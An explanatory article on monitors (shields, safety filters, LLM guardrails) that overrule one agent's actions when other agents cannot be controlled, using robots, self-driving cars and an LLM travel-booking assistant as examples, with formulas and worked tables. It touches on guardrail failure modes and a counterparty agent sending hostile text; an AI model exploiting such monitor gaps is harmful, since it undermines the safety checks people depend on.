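# Monitoring one AI agent among others that the monitor cannot control

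## The problem of monitoring one agent among many

A monitor is a component that checks the actions an automated agent proposes and can overrule them before they take effect. Engineers fit monitors to robots, aircraft and self-driving cars and, more recently, to software agents that run on large language models (LLMs). A monitor is called a shield in formal verification, a safety filter in control engineering and a guardrail among developers of LLM products. Often the monitor has authority over only one agent, the governed agent, but the outcome also depends on others, such as other drivers, pedestrians, pilots or another company's software. The monitor cannot stop, instruct or inspect these uncontrolled agents, so its designers have to make an assumption about how those agents will behave. That assumption heavily affects how safe the monitor is and how much useful work it lets through.

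For example, the monitor of a self-driving car on a motorway can brake or steer that car, but it cannot control the van alongside or the lorry behind.

Or take a traveller who asks an LLM assistant to book flights and a hotel for a conference, for at most $2,000. The assistant exchanges messages with its counterparty, a travel company's agent that holds the inventory and quotes the prices. The traveller's monitor can block a payment or remove a passport number from a message, but it cannot control the travel company's agent. Researchers already test this arrangement in *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark of conversations between agents, where a user's assistant plans travel with an external agent that has a database of priced and rated options (158 to 184 per domain). Companies have begun to try agent booking with real money. On 12 November 2026, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*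 (2026), Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live transaction in which an AI agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight, as a demonstration with no date for a commercial launch.

### The monitor's loop

At each step the monitor observes the situation and the governed agent's proposed action, and predicts what could follow. It then allows the action, changes it, or imposes a fallback, which is an action or plan that has already passed a safety check. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built this loop for agents that learn by trial and error, with a monitor called a shield. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it checks the chosen action and corrects it only if that action is unsafe.

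*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) divides such a device into a fallback policy that aims only to avoid catastrophe, a test of whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action, and a rule for choosing between the proposed action and the fallback. Suppose the car's planner proposes a move into the left lane. The monitor computes whether the car, once there, could still brake or steer to safety. It allows the move if so, and otherwise keeps the car in its lane or slows it down. For the trip, the assistant might propose to pay for an $1,850 package. The monitor checks the quote against the budget and the dates, and its fallback might be to hold the payment and ask the traveller.

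The monitor has to predict well past the next moment. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which the system must slow long before there is anything abnormal to detect. Bajcsy and Fisac give a similar example of a conversation in which a child asks a chatbot for help with food. The chatbot suggests a bowl, and two turns later the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The suggestion looked harmless, but it was the chatbot's last good chance to prevent this.

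Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, measured what happens when a monitor looks only one step ahead. In a simulated driving task, they trained a version of Llama Guard, an existing guardrail model, to predict whether the next move would cause a failure. Its only response to danger was to stop, and it completed no more trips safely than the unguarded models did. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the alarm came too late for any recovery to work. The guardrail that did better had learned to detect danger and to recover from it together, from outcomes many steps later. Stopping also made Llama Guard's failure rate look better than it should have, because the simulation ended before the crash. A real car at speed cannot stop instantly, and an assistant that stops halfway through booking a trip may leave its user with a flight and no hotel.

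### Failure, the safe set and three assumptions

Failure here means an outcome in the world, such as a collision, an overspent budget or a passport number in the wrong hands. Pandya and colleagues argue for this definition over the common practice of classifying text as harmful or harmless. They measure the distance to failure with a number called the margin, which is negative when the agent has failed. The margin is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle for a car, and the budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent.

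The safe set contains the situations from which the governed agent can still avoid failure, given what the designer assumes about everyone else. In one of Pandya and colleagues' shopping tasks, for example, the agent starts with an overfull cart, a $50 budget and time to remove at most five items before checkout. A cart is in the safe set exactly when removing its five most expensive items brings the total within $50. If the agent removes a cheap item instead, it can leave the safe set while several steps remain, and no later removals can then bring the total within budget.

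In that task nobody else acts. Bajcsy and Fisac write the definition for the case where somebody does:

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{h \in H}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

Here *z* is the present situation as the AI system represents it, *π* is the governed agent's plan, *h* is the other party's behaviour, and *ℓ* is the margin at time *t*. The formula picks the plan that stays as far from failure as possible at its closest point, assuming the other party behaves as harmfully as the set *H* permits. The safe set is every *z* for which *V* is zero or more. If a designer allows for more behaviours by the other party, *H* grows. This can only lower *V*, so the safe set shrinks and the monitor steps in more often.

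Nearly all of the dispute is about what *H* should contain. Under a worst-case assumption, it contains every action the uncontrolled agents could take, including the most harmful. Under a bounded assumption, it contains any action within stated limits, such as lawful or reasonably foreseeable behaviour. Under a cooperative assumption, which is narrower still, it contains only actions in which the other agents adjust to help avoid the failure.

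On the motorway, a monitor that assumes the worst case must allow for the van swerving into the car at any moment, so it can hardly let the car drive beside anything. Such a monitor is conservative, meaning that it blocks many actions that would have done no harm. If the monitor can assume limits on how hard the van may brake and how abruptly it may change lanes, it can calculate a following distance and let the car drive normally. A monitor that assumes the van will cooperate is permissive, meaning that it blocks little. It will also approve a merge into a gap that is too short unless the van slows down, which is a mistake if the van's driver is looking at a phone.

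For the trip, a worst-case monitor assumes that any message from the travel agent may be false or written to extract data. It therefore releases almost nothing about the traveller and trusts no price that it cannot enforce. A bounded monitor might assume that the travel agent will push expensive options and that a fare may rise by up to 5 percent between quote and payment, so with a $2,000 budget it approves quotes up to about $1,905. A cooperative monitor lets the assistant share the traveller's whole calendar and relies on the travel agent to point out a wrong date, which is unwise if the travel agent earns commission.

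One system can mix these assumptions. In the November demonstration, the user approved a specific booking and amount, and the payment would not go through if the transaction differed from that approval. The agent never saw the card number. This check blocks unapproved charges even if the travel agent acts in bad faith, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from revealing information in conversation or the airline from later cancelling the flight.

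Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filter of this kind permanently keeps the system out of failure if the system starts in a situation that passes the test. The proof holds however badly the governed agent plans, but only if the other agents' behaviour stays inside *H*. It also requires an accurate test, and learned tests are not yet accurate enough. The best guardrail in Pandya and colleagues' driving task detected only 56 percent of the moves from which its own fallback could not recover.

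### What a joint monitor can do

The problem looks different when one monitor has authority over every agent. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended the shield to groups of learning agents. Its centralised shield receives the actions that all the agents propose before any take effect, and replaces an unsafe combination with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.

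The running example is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each may move left, move right or stay. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, they would collide. The shield makes both stay and gives orange a small penalty so that it learns not to try again.

Without authority over orange, blue's monitor can no longer see orange's move in advance or cancel it. Staying put fails if orange moves left, and moving right fails unless orange also moves right. On the worst-case assumption, blue must therefore retreat, which it can do twice before it reaches the end of the corridor and orange's next step hits it. Since the two cannot pass each other, no starting position avoids this, so the worst-case safe set is empty. On the bounded assumption that orange never enters an occupied cell, blue can safely stand still for as long as orange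 keeps to it. On the cooperative assumption, blue may walk towards orange and expect it to back away. Only the assumption about orange differs between these cases. The joint shield prevented a collision by cancelling one move, but a monitor of blue alone can rule one out only by assuming something about how orange will move.

Joint authority is hard to scale because the computation needed to build a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. Their factored shields avoid this problem by dividing the map into blocks. Each shield covers one block, and an agent at the border has to ask to leave one shield and join the next. With four agents and 20,000 training episodes, factored shields allowed no collisions in either of two navigation tasks, compared with about 207 and 14,419 without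 them. However, every agent in those tasks obeyed the shields, whereas a stranger's car would not ask permission to cross from one block to another.

### The boxed-in car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, shows a limit on what a monitor of one agent can guarantee. It defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy road has no such action available, because it has nowhere to escape to and cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. A monitor could try to keep the car out of such positions, but they arise on any highway with more than two lanes, so a ban would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

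The argument applies whenever the monitor has neighbours it does not control, even if nobody is malicious and no equipment is faulty. Better sensors or a cleverer planner would not change it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore replace the promise that the car will never be in an accident with a promise that it will never cause one and will be careful enough to compensate for other drivers' *reasonable* mistakes. This assumes limits on what other drivers do. For example, their formula for a safe following distance depends on how hard the car in front may brake. Accidents would be eliminated only if every road user followed the same rules.

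They settle for a limit on risk where a rule of conduct cannot help, as with errors in the car's own sensing. Their target is a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatality per hour of driving, a thousand times lower than their figure for human drivers. A designer could try to limit the risk from other drivers in the same way, but would then need probabilities for how those drivers behave, which are also assumptions.

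### Three levels of governance

Organisation, as much as engineering, determines who has authority over which agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, sorts deployments of LLM agents by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction have in common. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) commissioned the study and published a summary under the same title, which starts from the premise that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

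At the first level, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel booking. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes a plain-text request to the company's booking agent. The booking agent guesses the missing details, choosing the wrong departure airport and a business-class fare. The remedy is a form with required fields, so that the booking agent stops when one is empty. The company can impose that form because it owns both agents.

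Under federated governance, several organisations share rules and infrastructure while each governs its own agents. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow a common international framework. But no participant can inspect another's agent or see its logs by default, and none can reverse a commitment on its own once it has crossed the boundary between organisations. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system, and participants who don't know each other start from distrust.

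The problem of monitoring one agent among others begins at the second level, but it can also arise unnoticed in a system that appears to be at the first. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may class its customer-service system as singular because it expects a human customer, when the customer has in fact sent an agent. The system then contains an agent that the company does not govern. Road traffic, which their study does not cover, resembles the federated level because drivers share a highway code, but no car's monitor can enforce it on another car.

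The trip can fall at any of the three, depending on whose agent is at the other end and what the two sides have agreed. The other side may refuse any agreement. Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights on customers' behalf. A traveller's monitor can keep the assistant from violating this ban but cannot change it.

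## Assuming the worst the other agents could do

The most cautious kind of monitor plans against an opponent who wants the failure to happen. Few drivers or pedestrians want this, but if the governed agent can stay safe against such an opponent, it can stay safe against anyone with the same available actions. The designer then needs to know only what the other agents can do, not what they are likely to do. Engineers call this planning problem a safety game.

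### The value function

In the game, the governed agent tries to keep its margin (its distance from failure) as large as possible, and the opponent tries to make it as small as possible. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) sets up safety this way for robots that learn. The opponent there is a disturbance acting on the robot, but the same mathematics covers another vehicle. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the solution for a robot among other agents:

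$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\,g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o}\ V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}$$

Here *x* is the present situation, including the positions and speeds of everyone involved, and *g(x)* is the current margin. The governed agent chooses *u^e* from its available actions, the other agents choose *u^o* from theirs, and *f* gives the situation that results from both choices. As in Bajcsy and Fisac's formula, *V(x)* is the smallest margin reached from *x* onward when the governed agent does its best to keep that margin large and the others do their best to make it small. The safe set contains every situation where *V(x)* is zero or more. The outer minimum ensures that larger margins later cannot make up for a failure now.

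Once *V* is known, the monitor can follow the rule stated in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The monitor lets a proposed action through if the next situation has a value of at least zero for every action the others could take. Otherwise it imposes the fallback, which is the action with the best worst-case value.

The order of the max and the min determines who reacts to whom. Suppose a delivery robot and a cyclist approach each other on a two-lane path. Each must pick a lane for the next step, and they collide if they pick the same one. The max is outside the min in the formula, so the robot picks first and the cyclist responds. Whichever lane the robot picks, the cyclist can pick it too, so the value is negative. If the min were outside, the cyclist would pick first, the robot would take the other lane, and the value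 would be positive.

Oh and colleagues describe this order as giving the opponent an informational advantage at every step. The assumption is pessimistic, since a real cyclist cannot see the robot's choice before making their own, but it fits the monitor's position because the monitor has to approve an action before it knows the reply. The advantage is limited in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), where the opponent may react to what the governed agent does but cannot use knowledge of its future actions. In the 2017 framework, the order stops mattering when time runs continuously and the two sides' inputs act separately on the motion, because the game then has a single well-defined value whichever side chooses first.

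### A corridor solved by hand

The equation defines *V* in terms of itself, so the usual way to solve it is to start with a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until *V* stops changing. A corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, gives an example small enough to work out on paper. A robot can use all four cells, but a forklift can use only cells 1, 2 and 3, because cell 0 is a recess too narrow for it. In each turn, first the robot and then the forklift moves one cell or stays put. They collide if either enters the other's cell. Let *g* be 1 when they are in different cells and −1 when they are in the same one, and write each situation as (robot, forklift). Nine situations involve no collision.

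The first guess is that *V* equals *g*, so all nine situations start out as safe. The first pass finds only one situation, (3, 2), where every robot move lets the forklift cause a collision at once. The robot is at the dead end with the forklift beside it. If the robot stays, the forklift hits it, and if it moves left, it hits the forklift.

The second pass treats (3, 2) as lost too, and so removes (3, 1) and (2, 1). From (3, 1), if the robot stays, the forklift moves to cell 2 and produces (3, 2). If the robot moves to cell 2 instead, the forklift hits it there. From (2, 1), the robot can avoid an immediate collision only by moving to cell 3, and the forklift again moves to cell 2 and produces (3, 2).

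The third pass changes nothing, so the calculation stops.

| Situation (robot, forklift) | First guess | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 1), (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The safe set consists of the six situations in which the robot is in the recess or between the recess and the forklift. In (3, 1), an empty cell separates the robot from the forklift and the collision is two turns away, but the robot can no longer prevent it. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) calls such states temporarily safe because they inevitably lead to failure in the worst case.

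The monitor can now use the table. In (1, 3), the robot may stay or retreat into the recess, because both options keep it in the safe set. If the robot proposes moving to cell 2, the monitor blocks the move, because the forklift could enter the same cell.

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields by the same kind of calculation and call the safe set the winning region. In their worked example, a controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. There is no second agent, so the calculation treats the water flows as the opponent's moves. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres a second may flow in, and there may be no outflow. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the full rate would add 6 litres and the tank could overflow before the valve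 may close again. The rule applies even though outflow would usually prevent this, because the outflow is not guaranteed.

### Checking one step ahead

Designers of moving robots often replace the full game with a check on the next step. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, derive one for teams of robots that treat another team as a moving obstacle with a known top speed. Say the proposed move would leave the robot at a distance *d* from the place where the other team is now. During a time step Δt the other team can travel at most Δt·*v*max, and the worst it can do is come straight at the robot. The distance left must still be at least the safety radius *r*:

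$$d-\Delta t\,v_{\max}\ \ge\ r$$

Suppose a position is 3 m from the other team, the safety radius is 1.5 m and each step lasts 0.5 s. If the other team's top speed is 2 m/s, it can cover 1 m in one step, which leaves 2 m, so the monitor allows the position. If its top speed is 4 m/s, it can cover 2 m, which leaves only 1 m, so the monitor forbids the position. The limit is 3 m/s, which leaves exactly 1.5 m. A designer can get the same answers by enlarging the safety radius, to 2.5 m in the first case and 3.5 m in the second, and treating the other team as stationary.

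This check comes from a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and that the controller must keep from falling too quickly. Nguyen and colleagues set *h* to the squared distance minus the squared radius and require it to keep at least a fraction 1 − γ of its value at each step, even after the worst move by the other team. That can be stricter than the radius check. Suppose the robot proposes to stand still 3 m from a team with a top speed of 2 m/s. Its *h* is 9 − 2.25 = 6.75, and in the worst case the team closes to 2 m and *h* drops to 4 − 2.25 = 1.75. With γ at 0.5, *h* may not fall below 3.375, so the robot has to back off by about 0.37 m, although its present position passes the radius check. The benefit is that the robot begins to give way earlier and more gently.

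Oh and colleagues combine the two ideas by using the game's own value function as the barrier. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, with a disturbance trained to make it fail. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials. With a filter that switches to the fallback only at the last moment, it stayed safe in 38 percent of trials, and with no filter, in 16 percent. In theory, the switching filter should also keep the robot in the safe set. But learned values contain errors, and waiting until the edge of the safe set leaves no margin for them, which may explain much of the gap.

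Unlike the game, the radius check and a hand-picked barrier don't plan ahead. In the example with a top speed of 2 m/s, the other team may be 2 m away after one step. The robot must then retreat at 1 m/s to pass the next check, and after that at 2 m/s for as long as the other team keeps approaching. A slower robot, or one with a wall behind it, runs out of permitted positions even though it passed every earlier check.

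Nguyen and colleagues simulated two pairs of robots crossing diagonally. One pair gave way, and the distance between the teams never fell below the threshold. However, each robot's own filter also enforced the speed limit that the other team relied on, and someone else's robot would not be guaranteed to obey that limit.

*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) applies the same reasoning to uncrewed boats. Each vessel cannot know how the others are about to steer, so it assumes that each will use its most harmful control input. This lets the method work in large groups where some vessels do not cooperate. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) covers groups in which only some robots are hostile. It splits the barrier condition into a part that the normal robots control and a part that the hostile ones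 control, and the normal robots must make up for the worst value of the hostile part.

### When every robot expects the worst of the rest

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) gives each robot in a group its own worst-case filter. Each robot knows the others' states but must act without knowing their actions. The filters use a barrier condition on the whole group, which would be easy to check if one computer chose all the actions. Each filter instead assumes the others will take the actions that make the condition hardest to meet. It then looks for the action that still meets the condition and is closest to the one its robot proposed.

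They prove that if even one robot finds such an action, the group meets the safety condition at that step, whatever the other robots do. This is a strong result for a monitor with authority over only one robot, but such an action may not exist.

On the two-lane path, for example, the robot and the cyclist are both safe if the robot goes left and the cyclist goes right, so a joint solution exists. But left is unsafe for the robot if the cyclist also goes left, and right is unsafe if the cyclist goes right. A joint monitor can choose a safe pair of actions, but the worst-case filter needs a single action that is safe whatever the cyclist does, and the robot has none.

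Lederer and colleagues therefore add a second rule for when the search fails. The designers compute a safe joint policy in advance, and each robot stays close enough to its part of that policy that the robots' combined deviations cannot use up the safety margin. This rule always has a solution. Switching between the two rules keeps the group's probability of leaving the safe region over a chosen number of steps below a calculated bound.

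But when no robot can pass the worst-case test, the second rule protects the group only if every robot follows it. A cyclist, for example, doesn't know the joint policy and can't be expected to follow it. A monitor of one robot among agents it doesn't control therefore benefits from the worst-case filter only while the filter can find a safe action, and has no guarantee when it can't.

How often that happens depends on the task. In a simulation of two robots pulling a shared mass on springs, the worst-case filter found an answer most of the time and failed mainly when a robot came close to its limit, which is where a monitor matters most. With switching, the group earned about as much reward and broke the limits about as often as under a centralised filter. In a second simulation, where the robots had to avoid each other, violations became more frequent as the group grew from two robots to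 four. Lederer and colleagues consider the method limited to small groups, partly because the search over the other agents' worst actions quickly becomes too large.

The simulations also give the theorem only limited support, because they set ε, the safety constant in its bound on failure, to zero. At that value, the bound allows a failure probability of up to 1 after the first step. The good results are evidence that the filter works in these tasks, but the proof does not explain them.

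### Weighing the others' moves by probability

A worst-case monitor gives a very unlikely move by another agent the same weight as a likely one. Probabilistic shields also search through the other agents' possible moves, but weight each move by its probability. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) presents one for an agent, such as a service robot in a factory, that shares corridors with other agents. The paper calls the other agents adversaries, although they are not trying to cause harm. The designer uses knowledge of the setting or observation to model how likely each adversary is to choose each route at a crossing.

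The governed agent makes decisions only at crossings, so the shield can do its calculations while the agent is in a corridor. When the agent leaves one crossing, the shield computes every place the other agents could be by the time it reaches the next, and the probability of each. For each route the agent could then take, the shield traces all the agents' possible movements over a fixed number of further turns, called the horizon, and adds up the probability of a collision. It assumes the agent will make the safest available choice at any later crossing.

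Suppose the next crossing leads to corridors A and B, and another robot will turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A left turn leads to a collision in A, and a right turn leads to a collision in B half the time. The risk is then 0.7 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B. A worst-case monitor would reject both corridors, since the other robot could cause a collision in either, but the probabilistic shield can distinguish them by risk. If the other robot turns left before the agent arrives, the shield has time to recalculate the risks as 1 for A and 0 for B.

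The shield then compares each risk with a threshold. Under the relative threshold of the 2020 design, it allows a route if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk of any route. With δ at 0.5, the shield blocks A, because 0.35 is greater than 0.15. With δ at 0.2, it allows A, because 0.14 is less than 0.15. This rule always leaves the agent at least one route, but even the safest route may be dangerous. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, adds an absolute threshold, which blocks every route above a fixed risk. If every route is above that risk, the shield allows the safest one.

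The shield was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze to eat apples of its own colour. A player wins by finishing its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. The shield protects one snake, and a separately trained program steers the other.

Computing the shield during play was practical for short horizons. Every computation took less than a second when looking up to 17 turns ahead. At 20 turns, the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 turns the average was more than ten seconds. Könighofer and colleagues cite a shield for a similar game that was computed in advance for every situation, which took about six hours even though it covered only 10 turns.

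With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost a game through a collision during training. In 100 games after training, with its shield still on, it won 96, while a snake that had learned without a shield won 54.

The 2022 experiments also tested whether an agent trained behind a shield learns to be safe on its own. Könighofer and colleagues used a more capable learner and gave it a reward for winning that encouraged it to take risks and cut off its rival. Some shields only blocked dangerous moves, while others, which they call informed shields, also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

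| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, blocks moves above 1% risk | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk | 741 | 925 |

The training method made little difference while the shield was on. Without the shield, Könighofer and colleagues found that every agent trained behind one did worse than the agent that had learned from its own crashes. They also counted more collisions among the shield-trained agents. An agent that never crashes gets little chance to learn which moves lead to a crash, and the penalties only partly made up for this. A developer who trains an agent behind a monitor should therefore keep the monitor in place when the agent goes into use.

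Shields that use probabilities can also model a true opponent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with software that builds the shield's model automatically. In one of them, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The software models this as a stochastic game, which combines chance events with an opponent who picks the most harmful move. Pranger and Könighofer set the permitted risk to zero, which in effect makes this the same safety game as in the corridor, because the shield allows only moves after which the adversary cannot catch the agent, however the adversary plays.

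The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid it, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training. Each result is an average of five runs. The adversary follows a fixed patrol route, so the shield guarded against many moves that the adversary never made. This extra caution did no visible harm because the grid still left a way to the goal. In a narrower grid, it could have kept the agent from leaving its starting position.

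### What the guarantee needs

A worst-case guarantee holds only if the list of the others' possible actions is complete. In the corridor, six situations are safe because the forklift cannot enter the recess. If it could, none would be safe, because it could follow the robot to either end. Similarly, if a robot's monitor assumes that others move at no more than 2 m/s, its guarantee does not cover somebody running at 4 m/s. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the shield wins if the environment does something their model rules out, and it then has no further requirements to meet. A probabilistic shield also needs the right probabilities, and a wrong model of the other agents can make a dangerous route look safe.

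The travel company's agent can send any text to the LLM assistant booking a trip. The set of all possible texts includes the worst message the agent could send, but it is too large for any monitor to search.

The monitor also has to know where every agent is. In the example with a top speed of 2 m/s, the robot had 0.5 m to spare. A position error of more than 0.5 m, or a measurement more than a quarter of a second old, would use up that margin. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where each robot has only estimates of the states of others. It tightens the safety condition enough that a robot which meets the tightened condition on the estimates also meets the true one. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, the normal robots allow for taking their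 measurements at different moments.

The remaining obstacle is the number of cases to check. The corridor had nine, but a real encounter involves positions, speeds and headings for every agent, and each added quantity multiplies the number of cases. With 20 values for each quantity, seven quantities give about 1.3 billion combinations and ten give about 10 trillion. Hu puts the practical limit for exact grid solutions at about seven quantities. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit has to list every state, which restricts it to small worlds.

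Beyond that size, designers train neural networks to approximate *V*. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does this by training one network to choose the robot's actions and another to choose the most harmful disturbance. The result is an estimate, so the proof for the exact game does not apply to it.

Hu reports a test of such an estimate in 1,000 simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian who was trying to cause a failure. The learned filter considered only the physical state of the car and the pedestrian, and it allowed for every action the pedestrian could take. This made the car very cautious but not reliably safe. The car stayed safe in only 77.7 percent of the encounters and completed its task in 37.6 percent. Hu's own filter considers fewer actions as the car infers what kind of person it is facing, so its safety depends on that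 inference.

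## The cost of caution and the case for expecting cooperation

A monitor can also fail by holding its agent back too often, even when nobody means any harm. A delivery robot crossing a crowded canteen, for example, may stop in the middle of the room because a diner could step into any path it considers. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. When a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner rejects every path, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a usable path usually exists. Trautman and Krause argued that the planner had to expect people to cooperate by making room, because better forecasts of each person's movements could not solve the problem.

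### How separate forecasts freeze a robot

The usual explanation for freezing is growing uncertainty. A planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds, and the forecast becomes less certain with each step because no new measurements arrive to correct it. Suppose the forecast allows a person to drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s. After one second the person may be anywhere in a strip 0.6 m wide, and after five seconds in a strip 3 m wide. The forecast for two people can then fill a corridor 6 m wide, although each is only about half a metre across. A worst-case monitor runs out of space sooner, because a person with a top speed of 2 m/s could be anywhere in a circle 20 m across after five seconds.

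If uncertainty were the whole problem, sharper forecasts would cure it, and many roboticists tried to produce them. Some built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at the level of the current measurement, since the robot would soon measure again and replan. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that this works in sparse crowds but argues that it must fail in dense ones. The argument supposes a perfect forecast, in which the planner knows exactly where each of *n* people will walk. The cost of a path for the robot is then

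$$J(f^R)=c\big(f^R,\bar f^{\,1},\dots,\bar f^{\,n}\big)$$

Here *f^R* is the robot's path, each *f̄* is the known path of one person, and the cost *c* is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for hitting anybody. Because the people's paths are fixed, an extra person never adds free space, so the cost of the best path cannot fall as the crowd grows. In a room of fixed size, the free paths eventually run out. Adding uncertainty to the forecast takes away more space.

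Real crowds don't fill up this way, because people react to each other. In a video Trautman uses as an example, filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich, several pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder move apart to let through someone coming the other way. A planner that had extended their paths in straight lines a moment earlier would have found no gap and gone around the whole group.

In this argument, a "perfect" forecast predicts where people will go regardless of what the robot does. A forecast of how they would respond to each of the robot's possible moves could find the gap, but it would already be a model of interaction. Trautman rejects such a forecast because a planner that treats people's movements as responses to its own choices can pick any path and assume the crowd will clear it, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Trautman instead treats the robot as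 one more member of the crowd and predicts everybody's paths together, so that neither the robot nor the people have priority.

Trautman first tested this idea on the ETH video by giving a planner the same start and destination as one of the filmed pedestrians. Over ten runs, a planner that forecast each person separately took paths about 6 percent longer than the pedestrians' own, while the cooperative planner's paths were about 2 percent shorter. Even with its detours, the separate planner passed within 8 pixels of somebody in one run, and Trautman counted only distances above 13 pixels as safe. The test shows that the cooperative planner can anticipate a gap, but not that people would open one for a robot, because the people in the video had already made room for the pedestrian whose place the planner took.

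### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman's method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths, which here gives higher probability to smooth paths that fit a person's recent positions. The planner starts with a separate forecast of this kind for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies them together with a term *ψ* that makes near-collisions unlikely:

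$$p(f^R,f^1,\dots,f^n\mid z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\psi\,\prod_{i}p(f^i\mid z^i),\qquad \psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\Big(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\Big)$$

The measurements so far are *z*, the products over *i* and *j* include the robot, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distance between agents *i* and *j* at time *τ* is *d*, and *h* is roughly the closest that two pedestrians come when they pass each other. Trautman set *α*, the strength of the term, between 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, the term multiplies the probability of a joint outcome by 0.01 if two agents are in the same place, by 0.40 if they are *h* apart, and by 0.87 if they are 2*h* apart. It has almost no effect at greater distances.

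Suppose a robot and a person walk straight towards each other, and consider only the moment they meet. Each can keep straight or step aside by a distance *h*, and they step in opposite directions. When each is forecast separately, the robot keeps straight with probability 0.7, because that is the direct way to its goal, and the person with probability 0.6.

| Robot | Person | Separate forecasts | ψ | Product | Share of total |
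|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Aside | Straight | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.072 | 25% |
| Straight | Aside | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.112 | 38% |
| Aside | Aside | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.104 | 36% |

The robot takes its next step from the most probable joint outcome, so it keeps straight and relies on the person to step aside. A noncooperative planner would instead assume that the person follows the more likely path, straight ahead. Keeping straight would then score 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and stepping aside would score 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, so the planner would step aside.

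The example also shows the risk of assuming that both parties avoid collisions. That assumption alone lowers the probability that the person keeps straight from 60 to 26 percent in the joint forecast, although the person has done nothing to suggest they are less likely to do so.

New measurements can correct the mistake. If the person keeps coming and the separate forecast that they will go straight ahead rises to 0.95, the most probable outcome is that the robot steps aside. Trautman relies on this correction to deal with people who don't cooperate. It works only if there is still time to act. Trautman's robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s and could stop in about half a second, but a car at speed has much less room for a late correction.

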